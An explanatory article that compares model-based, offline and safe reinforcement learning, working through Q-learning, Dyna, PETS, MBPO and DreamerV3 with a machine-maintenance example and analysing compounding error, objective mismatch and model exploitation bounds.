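# Model-based, offline and safe reinforcement learning: when to use each and how each fails

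## The learning problem and its three scarce resources

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, such as a game, a robot arm or a cooling plant, then observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. The reward measures how good the immediate result was but does not show which action would have been best. From many such trials, the agent has to learn to earn as much reward as possible in the long run. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Go, control robots and fine-tune chatbots.

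Ordinary reinforcement learning methods need many trials, which are hard to get outside games and simulators. Each trial may take an hour of machine time, the owner may refuse to let a half-trained program control the system, or a single bad trial may break something. Model-based, offline and safe reinforcement learning address these three problems respectively, and all three start from the same ordinary method.

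### States, actions and values

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, introduces the set-up with a short example. An agent in state 65 has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives a reward of -4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time receives a reward of 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state had two different results, which the theory allows as long as the probabilities of those results stay fixed.

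The formal name for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes an exercise small enough to solve by hand. The state is whether a machine is running or broken at the start of each week. The machine brings in $100 in a week without a failure and nothing in a week with one. If it is running, the owner can pay $20 for maintenance, which leaves a 0.4 chance of failure that week, or skip maintenance and face a 0.7 chance. If it is broken, the owner can repair it for $40, again with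 a 0.4 chance of failure that week, or replace it for $150 with a new machine that is certain to run through its first week. The reward is the week's profit, so maintaining a running machine earns an average of 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 dollars.

The agent maximizes the return, which is the sum of rewards with each successive reward multiplied by another factor of γ. In the exchange above, the rewards were 7, −4 and 5, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 7 − 3.6 + 4.05 = 7.45.

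The discount factor γ can change which action is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a corridor of five cells in which both end cells stop the game and one of them pays a reward of 1. With γ = 0, only the final step onto the goal has any value. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can step away, turn round and still collect the full reward. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal from the middle is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.729, so the agent prefers the direct route. Kaelbling and colleagues give a case with three possible first actions in which the second is best at γ = 0.9 and the first at γ = 0.2.

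A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state: "maintain when running, repair when broken" is one. The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-function assumes the best possible behavior afterwards, and whoever has it needs nothing else, because the best action in any state is the one with the largest Q-value. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

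Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. For the machine, with γ = 0.9 and no end date in place of the exercise's four weeks, the equation has this solution:

| State | Action | Average profit this week | Chance of running next week | Q-value |
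|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Maintain | 40 | 0.6 | 328 |
| Running | Skip maintenance | 30 | 0.3 | 312.6 |
| Broken | Repair | 20 | 0.6 | 308 |
| Broken | Replace | −50 | 1.0 | 245.2 |

The value in the first row satisfies 40 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 328 + 0.4 × 308) = 328. Skipping maintenance costs 10 dollars that week but 15.4 dollars in the long run, because it leaves the owner with a broken machine more often.

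### Learning the values from experience

Anyone who knows the probabilities can solve the Bellman equation directly. Reinforcement learning is for the case where nobody does. Q-learning, the classic method, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step. Having taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′, the agent applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

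where α is a small learning rate. The bracket holds the difference between what the step suggests the action is worth and what the table said before.

Suppose the estimate for maintaining a running machine is 300, the best estimate for a broken one is 280, and α is 0.1. The owner maintains the machine and it fails anyway. The reward is −20, so the step gives a value of −20 + 0.9 × 280 = 232, and the estimate drops from 300 to 293.2. Had the machine kept running, the step would have given 80 + 0.9 × 300 = 350, and the estimate would have risen to 305. The update doesn't use the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 directly, but they affect the estimate through how often each result occurs.

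The update also does not depend on how the agent chose a, and its maximum uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, so it can learn about one policy from steps that another policy, the behavior policy, produced. An on-policy method such as REINFORCE or PPO improves the policy it uses to act, so it needs fresh steps after each change. According to Gammelli and colleagues, on-policy methods are simpler and tend to be more reliable, while off-policy methods are harder to keep stable but can use data from human demonstrators or a conventional controller.

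Off-policy learning also lets the agent learn from the same experience more than once. The agent stores each step in a replay buffer and draws old steps from it at random for further updates, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls "learning from remembered transitions". Random draws also help because consecutive steps resemble each other, and most training procedures work best on independent examples. The agent usually keeps adding steps to the buffer as it acts.

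Tables stop working when the states are camera images or the actions are motor torques. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can generalize to states it has never visited. This weakens the guarantees, and Murphy warns that Q-learning may diverge with such approximations. When actions are continuous, finding the one with the largest Q-value also becomes a search problem in itself.

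Actor-critic methods avoid the search by adding a second learned component. The actor is the policy, usually a network that outputs actions. The critic is a Q-function, which estimates the return that follows from a state and action, though in some algorithms it estimates only the value of the state. Without a critic, the actor is trained on the total reward of whole episodes, which depends heavily on luck. The critic provides a steadier estimate, and many versions subtract the average value of the state to measure whether an action was better than the actor's usual choice. For an owner who always maintains and repairs, skipping maintenance once has a value of 312.6 and the state has an average value of 328. The difference is −15.4, so training makes skipping less likely.

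### What the ordinary method takes for granted

All of this assumes that the agent can try an action, see the result and correct its estimate as often as it likes. The convergence theorem for Q-learning uses the most extreme form of this assumption. The estimates reach their true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

The assumption allows the agent to correct an estimate that is too high, because the high estimate leads it to keep trying the action. Suppose the table starts with a value of 400 for replacing a broken machine, when the true value is 245.2, and every other entry is correct. The agent will replace the machine at each breakdown, and each replacement will lower the estimate. With α = 0.1, it takes nine replacements for the estimate to fall below 308, the value of a repair. After that the agent repairs the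 machine, and the error does no further damage.

If an agent's estimate of an action's value is too low, the agent avoids that action and never corrects the estimate. Ordinary methods therefore add deliberate exploration. The most common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but takes a random action with a small probability ε.

Suppose now that trials are scarce. Nine purchases mean nine breakdowns, and in this example correcting one entry in a table of four takes about 28 weeks on average from the first breakdown to the ninth. The count grows with the size of the problem. Kaelbling and colleagues report that Q-learning needed 531,000 steps to arrive at the best policy in a maze of 3,277 cells. A computer can simulate that many steps quickly, but *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes real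 systems whose steps last from an hour to several months. At one step an hour, the maze would take 60 years. Interaction, meaning steps taken in the real environment while learning, is then the scarce resource. Model-based reinforcement learning reduces the need for it by fitting a predictor of the environment to the steps already taken and practicing on its predictions. In the same maze, Dyna, an early example, needed 62,000 steps, and a refinement called prioritized sweeping needed 28,000. Both required more computation, with roughly six and two times as many value updates as Q-learning, respectively. The maze favors these methods, though, because its moves always have the same result, so one trial of a move is enough to predict it correctly from then on.

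In other problems, the agent is not allowed to try actions while it learns. A hospital or a plant operator has a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states produced by earlier decision-makers, and will not let a new policy act until there is some evidence that it works. Offline reinforcement learning uses only such a log. Off-policy updates can learn from this data, but if the log contains no replacements, the false 400 is never corrected, and the finished policy buys a new machine at every breakdown. Offline methods therefore keep the policy or its value estimates close to what the log supports.

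The third scarce resource is the safety budget: the amount of harm or cost that may occur during learning or after deployment. ε-greedy exploration ignores how bad an action is estimated to be. In Murphy's comparison, with ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the worse one 5 percent of the time, whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. At one decision a minute, it takes 72 actions a day that it already estimates to be worse. The information gained justifies this when a mistake loses only a few points. Almost all physical systems, however, can damage themselves or their surroundings, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note, and this can happen as easily during training as afterwards. Safe reinforcement learning keeps within the safety budget either by limiting expected cost while maximizing reward or by checking actions before they take effect. These two approaches offer different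 guarantees. Some methods break the limits during training and only the finished policy respects them, so they are of no use when training takes place on the real machine.

### Which shortage binds

Most real problems are short of all three resources to some degree, so it helps to identify the binding resource, the one where a little more would improve the policy most. An hour on a robot and a gigabyte of records have no common unit, so the comparison has to be between amounts that take about the same effort to obtain.

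The resource that limits learning may not be the one that looks smallest. Suppose an owner has ten years of weekly records, only 520 steps, and nobody replaced the machine in that time. The limit is permission to try replacement, because a handful of trials would show what it does and ten more years of the same records would not. For larger cases, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose training on portions of the log of different sizes and measuring how good each resulting policy is. If the policies stop improving well before the full log is used, more records of the same kind are not what is needed.

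The three families address different parts of the learning problem. Model-based methods concern where the experience comes from, offline methods whether the agent can collect more of it, and safe methods what must not happen along the way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) accordingly treats online and offline learning as two problem settings, and model-free and model-based learning as two classes of algorithm that apply in both. The families can also be combined, for example by fitting a model to logged data or putting a cost limit on an offline policy. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides a test suite for the second combination.

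Learning a safe policy from logs is hard because operators avoid accidents, so the logs contain few examples of the events the policy must avoid. Safety constraints can also conflict with the task. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) found in its experiments that such constraints quickly degraded performance when the agent handled the trade-off naively, although workable compromises existed.

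It makes sense to check for a good simulator before choosing any of the three families. A simulator that is faithful to the real system and takes little compute to run provides practically unlimited data, and a crash in it harms nobody. This removes the shortage of interaction and often the shortage of safety budget, though a policy that will later run on real equipment must still respect that equipment's limits. The default is then ordinary model-free learning, with no learned model and no special caution, which has produced superhuman play in games that computers can simulate exactly. Such simulators are hard to build for many real systems. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues name data-center cooling and the handling of soft objects as too complex to model properly, and robot assembly of arbitrary parts as too varied for anyone to model each case.

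## How a learned model saves interaction

When no good simulator exists, an agent can try to learn one. This learned model, also called a world model, is trained by ordinary supervised learning on the real steps collected so far. It can then generate as many simulated steps as computing time allows.

Old data also stay useful for longer when training a model than when training a critic. A critic estimates the return of one particular policy, so its targets change whenever the policy improves. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) does not depend on the policy, so steps collected by a poor early policy are still valid training data for the model.

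### Dyna: extra updates between real steps

Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990) keeps a table of counts beside the table of Q-values. Kaelbling and colleagues describe what the agent does after each real step:

1. It adds the step to the counts for (s, a). These give an estimated probability T̂(s, a, s′) for each next state and an average reward R̂(s, a).
2. It recomputes the value of that pair from the estimates: Q(s, a) := R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ T̂(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′).
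3. It picks k state-action pairs at random and recomputes their values in the same way, without taking a real step.
4. It chooses the next action from the new Q-values, with some exploration.

The formula has no learning rate because the counts already average the observed outcomes. In the machine example, Q-learning needed nine purchases to correct the false value of 400 for replacing a broken machine. With Dyna, one purchase records a reward of −50 and a running machine in the counts, and the update immediately sets the value to −50 + 0.9 × 328 = 245.2. Q-learning with a learning rate of 1 would be just as quick, since a replacement always has the same result, but its estimates for maintenance would jump with every failure.

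In larger problems, most of the saving comes from the random updates in step 3. Suppose a corridor has 20 cells, with a reward just past the last one. On the first trip, Q-learning changes only the value of the last cell, and on the second trip the value of the cell before it, so the reward affects the starting cell only after 20 trips. Dyna can carry the value back to the starting cell after one trip by replaying remembered moves, but random replay may need several hundred updates to update the cells in the right order. Prioritized sweeping records which states lead to which. When a state's value changes, it first updates the states that lead to that state, so the corridor takes about 20 updates.

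Here are the full counts from Kaelbling and colleagues' maze:

| Method | Real steps | Value updates | Updates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 531,000 | 531,000 | 1 |
| Dyna | 62,000 | 3,055,000 | 49 |
| Prioritized sweeping | 28,000 | 1,010,000 | 36 |

All three methods explored in the same way, by treating any unvisited state as a goal, so exploration does not explain the gap. Whether it is worth doing more updates to save real steps depends on how long a step takes compared with an update. If one real step takes as long as c updates, the total time, measured in updates, is 531,000 × (c + 1) for Q-learning and 62,000 × c + 3,055,000 for Dyna. Dyna is faster once c exceeds about 5.4. Prioritized sweeping already beats Q-learning when a step takes about as long as an update. A robot that acts 20 times a second spends 50 milliseconds on each step, long enough for thousands of table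 updates.

### Planning each action with the model

Dyna uses its model to improve a table of values. An agent can also use a model to plan each action when it needs one, without storing a policy. Engineers call this model predictive control. The agent solves a short planning problem, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this with neural networks as the model.

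At every real step, the PETS planner draws many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It then draws new candidates close to the best ones. After a few rounds, the agent executes the first action of the best sequence and discards the rest. Because the next plan starts from a real observation, prediction errors have little time to grow.

The model is an ensemble of several networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents chance in the environment, such as whether a well-maintained machine fails anyway. Disagreement between the networks represents lack of data, since their predictions diverge where there are few examples. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) call this second kind of uncertainty crucial, because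 a policy can exploit the model's errors where data are scarce. PETS spreads the simulated runs of each candidate action sequence over the networks, so a sequence for which only one network predicts a high reward gets a mediocre average.

The drawback is that the planner searches while the system is running, so the same robot would have to finish each search within its 50 milliseconds. The planner also ignores any reward beyond its horizon. Janner and colleagues found that purely model-based methods such as PETS had trouble with many-jointed bodies such as Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

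### MBPO: short rollouts from real states

Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues proposed in the same paper, goes back to a learned policy and uses the ensemble to generate training data for it. The policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular off-policy method that adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied. MBPO repeats this loop:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven networks to all the real steps so far.
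2. Act in the environment with the current policy for 1,000 steps and store each one.
3. For each real step, draw 400 states from the stored ones. From each state, let the current policy act in the model for k steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each transition, and put the results in a separate buffer.
4. For each real step, make 20 to 40 SAC updates on the data in that buffer.

When each imagined rollout is one step long (k = 1), the model generates 400 imagined steps for every real one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, k rises to 15 during training, which raises the number to 6,000.

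The main new idea is where the rollouts in step 3 start. Several earlier methods began every rollout at the start of the task, so they needed very long rollouts, in which errors accumulate, to reach the later part of a 1,000-step task. A rollout that branches from a recorded state can cover any part of the task in a few steps. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that such branching reduces the error in the predicted return.

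Even a single imagined step adds to the real data, because the model predicts the result of the action that the current policy would take in a recorded state, while the data contains only the result of the action that an earlier policy took there. On Hopper, Janner and colleagues kept much of the benefit with the rollout length k fixed at 1. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies than short ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

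On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. Its training on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged body, took the equivalent of 14 and 40 minutes of real time. Janner and colleagues also ran SAC without the model but with a similarly high number of updates per real step, and it learned only slightly faster than usual. They suggest that model-generated data reduce the risk of overfitting, which otherwise limits how many updates can be made on a small set of real steps. The evidence for MBPO is mainly experimental, since its first error bounds, taken literally, imply that it is best not to use the model at all.

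The many updates make MBPO slow. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) reports that MACURA, a descendant of MBPO that adapts the rollout length, took 104 hours to run 500,000 steps of the Humanoid task, while the paper's own method took 5.2 hours. That method first runs the policy in the model for 20 steps to find states that the current policy would reach. From those states, it runs 5 more steps and differentiates through them. Because the model is a neural network, the method can directly compute how the predicted rewards would change with the policy's parameters. This makes each update more informative, and one update per real step is enough. Across five tasks, MACURA took 16.8 times as long on average and was no more sample-efficient.

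### Learning in a latent space

A model that predicts a robot's joint angles and speeds has to predict a few dozen numbers. A camera image has thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant to the task. Latent-space methods therefore compress each observation into a shorter code, the latent state, and learn to predict how that code changes.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the best-known example. An encoder turns each observation into a code, and a recurrent network carries a memory of earlier steps. Other networks use the code and the memory to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder reconstructs the observation, which forces the code to retain information about it. The actor then practices inside the model. It starts from the codes of recorded moments and acts for 16 imagined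 steps, and the actor and critic learn from the predicted rewards. This practice requires no images, so a single graphics processor can run thousands of rollouts in parallel. In the real environment, the actor acts without planning.

DreamerV3's imagined rollouts last 16 steps, but a task may last thousands. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 16 steps away still counts for 95 percent of its value, so most of the return can come after the rollout ends. The critic has to estimate that later return at the last imagined step.

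MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, learns a model without a decoder. The model predicts rewards, values and good moves, and MuZero uses it to search a tree of possible moves. The theory behind such models is value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the environment for a given set of policies and value functions if, for every policy and value function in the set, a Bellman update with the model gives the same result as one with the true transition rule.

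In the machine example, maintaining a running machine leads to a running machine worth 328 with probability 0.6, or a broken one worth 308 with probability 0.4. Suppose a model always predicted a single made-up state worth 320. It would give the correct Q-value, 40 + 0.9 × 320 = 328, although no real machine is ever in that state. Such a model can ignore everything that does not affect the return, but it could not be used to predict something else, such as how often the owner will have to call a mechanic.

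Experiments can partly settle which kind of prediction works better. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, blocking either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the code. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. A plausible reason is that rewards may be rare, while every image provides thousands of numbers to learn from. The drawback is that the model also has to learn about scenery that is irrelevant to the task.

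TD-MPC2, which Hansen and colleagues published in 2024, has no decoder but predicts its own next code as well as rewards and values. It plans a few steps ahead by model predictive control and uses a critic to estimate the return after those steps. Kubo and colleagues compared their ensemble method with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. Halfway through training, it clearly outscored DreamerV3, and its results varied less than TD-MPC2's. The ensemble works without a learned code, so compression does not seem essential when the state is already a short list of numbers.

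### How much interaction these methods need

In a test on 26 Atari games with 400,000 frames each, about two hours of play, DreamerV3 beat every method in the comparison except EfficientZero. EfficientZero also learns a model, which it uses for search, and it restarts levels early to get more varied data. In a set of 3D mazes and similar tasks, DreamerV3 needed 100 million frames to overtake two model-free systems that had trained for a billion steps. Hafner and colleagues point out that those systems were not designed to save data.

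DreamerV3 was also the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a staged curriculum. Every training run succeeded within 100 million steps. At the game's 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play, whereas an experienced human finds a diamond in about 20 minutes. Learning with a model can therefore still take a great deal of interaction. Larger networks and more updates per step both reduced the amount DreamerV3 needed, but they required more computation.

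Physical robots are a harder test because every step takes real time. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier version of Dreamer on a four-legged Unitree A1 without a simulator. The robot started on its back. It could roll over within 5 minutes, stand about 20 minutes later and walk after about an hour, or 72,000 steps. The researchers then began pushing it with a pole, and within 10 minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. SAC learned to roll over in the same time but never stood up, though the comparison shows only one training run.

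Wu and colleagues also trained a robot arm to move balls between two bins from camera images. The arm received 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin and earned 10 for dropping it in the other. After 8 hours with Dreamer, the arm moved 2.5 balls a minute. With two model-free methods, Rainbow and PPO, it learned only to pick balls up and drop them back in the same bin.

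### How much of the advantage remains

Model-free methods have improved since then. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught the same type of robot to walk in 20 minutes and 20,000 steps without a model. They used a version of SAC that made up to 20 critic updates per real step. The extra updates mattered in their tests, as did layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network and keeps the critic stable.

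The two robot experiments do not show which approach is faster, because the tasks differed. Smith and colleagues restricted each joint to a narrow range around a standing pose, which they found crucial, and used a separately learned policy to put the robot back on its feet after falls. Dreamer also had to learn to roll over and stand, and needed roughly 35 minutes for the walking alone. Smith and colleagues' result does show that SAC's failure in the Dreamer experiment was not a failure of model-free learning in general. If MBPO's imagined data helped partly by preventing overfitting, normalization can provide some of that help without a model. BRO and SimBa, two model-free designs from 2024, extend this approach to much larger networks.

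MR.Q, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), borrows from model-based methods more directly. It trains an encoder to predict the next code, the reward and the end of the episode over a short horizon, much as a latent model does. The critic and the policy then learn from the encoded real steps. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MR.Q never plans or produces rollouts, so the predictions serve only to make the code more informative. According to *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MR.Q has far fewer parameters than its model-based counterpart and trains much faster.

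This suggests that a learned model helps partly by giving the agent a good representation of the state, which an agent can have without training on imagined experience. DreamerV3 depends on its reconstruction signal, which fits that explanation.

A new project may therefore not get the tenfold saving that MBPO showed over SAC in 2019. Kubo and colleagues use SAC as their only model-free baseline, so their results do not measure the advantage over newer model-free methods. For control from joint angles and speeds, a well-regularized model-free learner may need no more interaction than a model-based one, and it is simpler to build. The model-based advantage seems more reliable when the agent receives only images, rewards are rare and interaction is limited to a few hours, as with the robot arm and the two-hour Atari test. However, those comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, before MR.Q.

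### When a learned model is worth having

The clearest reason to learn a model is that real steps take much longer than computation. At one step an hour, even a slow method like MACURA can finish its updates well before the next observation.

The agent must also be able to learn the dynamics from the data it can collect. This is easier when similar states lead to similar outcomes, as they mostly do for a robot's joints in free motion, and harder when the outcome depends on things the agent cannot observe, such as other drivers' intentions.

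A learned model is more useful when several tasks share one environment. Suppose the price of a new machine falls from $150 to $70. An owner who knows the learned failure probabilities can calculate, without new trials, that replacing a broken machine is now worth 366 and repairing it 354. With only a table of Q-values, the owner would have to learn this from further breakdowns. Wu and colleagues make the same argument for robots, although each robot in their experiments learned only one task. The advantage applies to models that predict what happens, and much less to value-equivalent models, which may have discarded information the new task requires. Model-free methods can also share some knowledge between tasks. The multitask version of MR.Q does so by giving its encoder a description of the task along with the observation.

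A fast simulator removes the need for a learned model. Smith and colleagues cite a team that gathered 80 hours of simulated walking in 20 minutes. Computation is then the limit, as Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, and a learned model would only require more computation.

A model can also be harder to learn than the policy. To fold a towel, a robot may only need to find two corners and bring them to the other two, but predicting the towel's shape along the way means predicting every wrinkle. A model that predicts only rewards and values avoids some of this work. If the policy is simple, learning it directly may take fewer trials than learning how cloth moves.

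## How errors in a learned model mislead the policy

Every learned model has errors, and these can mislead a policy trained on it. In compounding error, small errors grow as a rollout gets longer. In objective mismatch, training makes the model accurate about things that hardly affect the policy's choices and inaccurate about things that do. In model exploitation, the policy learns behavior that scores well only because the model is wrong. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

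### Compounding error

In a rollout, the model's first prediction becomes the starting point for its second. Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and the real system stretches any gap between two states by at most a factor L per step. After one step, the gap between the predicted state and the real one is at most ε. The next step stretches that gap to Lε and adds a new error of ε. After H steps, the gap is at most

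ε + Lε + L²ε + … + L^(H−1)ε = ε · (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, and a state that is a robot's position in meters, this comes to a possible error of about 6 centimeters after 5 steps and 11.6 meters after 50.

Most of that growth comes from L. Halving ε only halves the gap, but with L = 0.9 the gap never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. L is below 1 in a system that settles by itself, such as a room whose temperature drifts back to the outside temperature. It is above 1 for a robot balancing on one leg, because a small lean quickly grows until the robot falls.

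The formula assumes that ε holds at every state the rollout reaches. Engineers usually measure the error on held-out records, which contain only real states. A long rollout can drift into states unlike any record, where predictions may be much worse, so the gap can grow faster than the measured error suggests. The gap can also grow more slowly, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

Janner and colleagues recorded a 450-step hopping sequence and ran the same actions through their model 1,000 times. The regular up-and-down motion gradually blurred, and the predictions spread further apart. MBPO's short rollouts and PETS's constant replanning both limit this spread.

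### Objective mismatch

Model training usually maximizes likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded next states and rewards. Every prediction error on this data lowers the likelihood, whether or not it would change a decision. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named the resulting problem objective mismatch in 2020.

The machine from the first section shows how a more likely model can give a worse policy. Suppose two models predict repairs and replacements correctly but are wrong about how often a running machine fails. The owner repairs every breakdown. The last two columns give the value of a running machine if the owner always maintains it and if the owner never does.

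| | Failure chance with maintenance | Failure chance without | Value if always maintained | Value if never maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real machine | 0.40 | 0.70 | 328 | 250 |
| Model A | 0.48 | 0.62 | 272 | 296 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 512 | 376 |

Model A's estimates of both failure chances are closer to the truth than Model B's, so a long record of real weeks would be more probable under Model A, and training would select it. But Model A estimates that maintenance lowers the chance of failure by 14 percentage points, when the real reduction is 30. An owner who relies on it stops maintaining the machine and loses 78 dollars of value. Model B is far off on both failure chances and overstates every value, but it leads to the best policy because it gets the effect of maintenance right.

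With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the most likely model is the true one and the mismatch disappears. The mismatch matters when data are limited or the model is too small to fit everything, because the model then can't be accurate everywhere. Value-equivalent models, such as MuZero's, are one response to this problem.

### Model exploitation

A policy trained in a learned model can score well by exploiting the model's errors as easily as by finding behavior that works in the real environment. For example, if a model of a maze sometimes lets the agent pass through a wall, the best-scoring route may go through that wall.

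Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. For a given task and set of policies, the model is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Model A fits this definition because never maintaining is worth more than always maintaining in the model, but less on the real machine. The definition adapts an earlier definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

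The main theorem applies to policy sets that contain an open subset. Roughly, this means that some policy in the set can have its action probabilities changed slightly in any direction and still be in the set. For such a set, every model has a reversed pair unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or all the policies earn the same return in the model or in the environment. This holds even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

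The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in the environment but lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Such a change exists unless the direction of steepest improvement is the same in the environment and the model at every policy. The paper proves that in that case the two rankings agree completely.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. By definition, a model that does not rank all policies as the environment does gets some comparison wrong. The theorem adds that these disagreements cannot all involve ties, so the model must rank the worse policy higher in at least one pair. With a short list of policies there may be no such reversal, as with Model B and the two policies in the table. The paper identifies no simple condition that rules out reversals for finite lists in general.

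A reversed pair also does no harm unless the optimizer chooses the policy that is worse on the real machine. Model B has reversed pairs too. For example, an owner who always repairs but skips maintenance one time in ten scores higher on the real machine than one who always maintains but replaces one broken machine in ten (318 against 306), but lower in Model B (495 against 501). A thorough search of Model B still ends at "maintain and repair", which is the right policy. In Model A, the reversed pair includes the best-scoring policy, so a better optimizer is more likely to choose the wrong one.

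### How far ahead a model is safe

Since small reversals matter little, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks when the model can reverse a difference larger than some tolerance τ, measured both in the model and in the environment. The answer depends on the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count towards the return, and on the model error δ. Here δ is a total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to the same set of next states. It refers to the worst state and action anywhere. For rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds τ as long as the effective horizon is at most

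½ · [ 1 + τ + √( (1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ ) ]

With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, or γ = 0.91. The more usual γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, where keeping reversals below 1 requires a model error of about 0.0001. If the error is still 0.01 at that horizon, the formula allows reversals of almost 50, and the highest possible return is 100.

The bound is tight, so improving it requires assuming more about the environment. δ is very hard to measure because it covers every state and action, including those missing from the data. If the model is completely wrong about a single state-action pair, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 shrinks to 2 steps. The theorems also cover only finite sets of states and actions, which excludes most robots. The formula roughly shows how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon grows, but it is not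 suitable for setting γ for a neural network model.

### What the MBPO bounds guarantee

Janner and colleagues derived bounds for MBPO that use an average error instead of the worst case. Their first one covers rollouts that run through the model from start to finish. It guarantees that the real return is at least the return in the model minus

C = 2γ · r_max · (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 · r_max · ε_π / (1 − γ)

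Here r_max is the largest possible reward. The model error ε_m is again a total variation distance, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The policy shift ε_π measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the data-collecting policy.

If γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, no policy can earn more than 100. A model error of 0.01 with no policy shift gives a penalty of C = 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198. A policy that scores a perfect 100 in the model is therefore guaranteed to earn at least −98 in the environment, a bound too low to be useful. The penalty is so large because an error at any step can affect all later steps, so the penalty grows with the square of the horizon.

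The bound for MBPO's actual procedure, with rollouts of k steps that branch from recorded states, replaces C with

2 · r_max · [ γ^(k+1) · ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k · ε_π / (1 − γ) + k · ε_m′ / (1 − γ) ]

where ε_m′ is the model error at the states that the new policy visits. The first two terms shrink as k grows, because longer rollouts depend less on what the old policy did. The last term grows with k, because every imagined step adds model error. For γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and a policy shift of 0.01, the whole expression simplifies to 200 × (0.99^k + k · ε_m′), with these results:

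| Model error ε_m′ | Best rollout length k | Penalty at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 or 1 | 200 |
| 0.009 | 11 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 69 | 169 |

By this measure, the model is worth using once its error is smaller than the policy shift. An earlier version of the bound assumed that ε_m′ was ε_m + 2ε_π instead of measuring it. That value is always larger than the policy shift, so the best rollout length was always 0, which meant not using the model at all.

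To replace that assumption, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and measured the model's loss on data from each later version. The loss rose as the policy moved away from the original data, but more slowly when the model had more training data. This supports using the model for at least a few steps.

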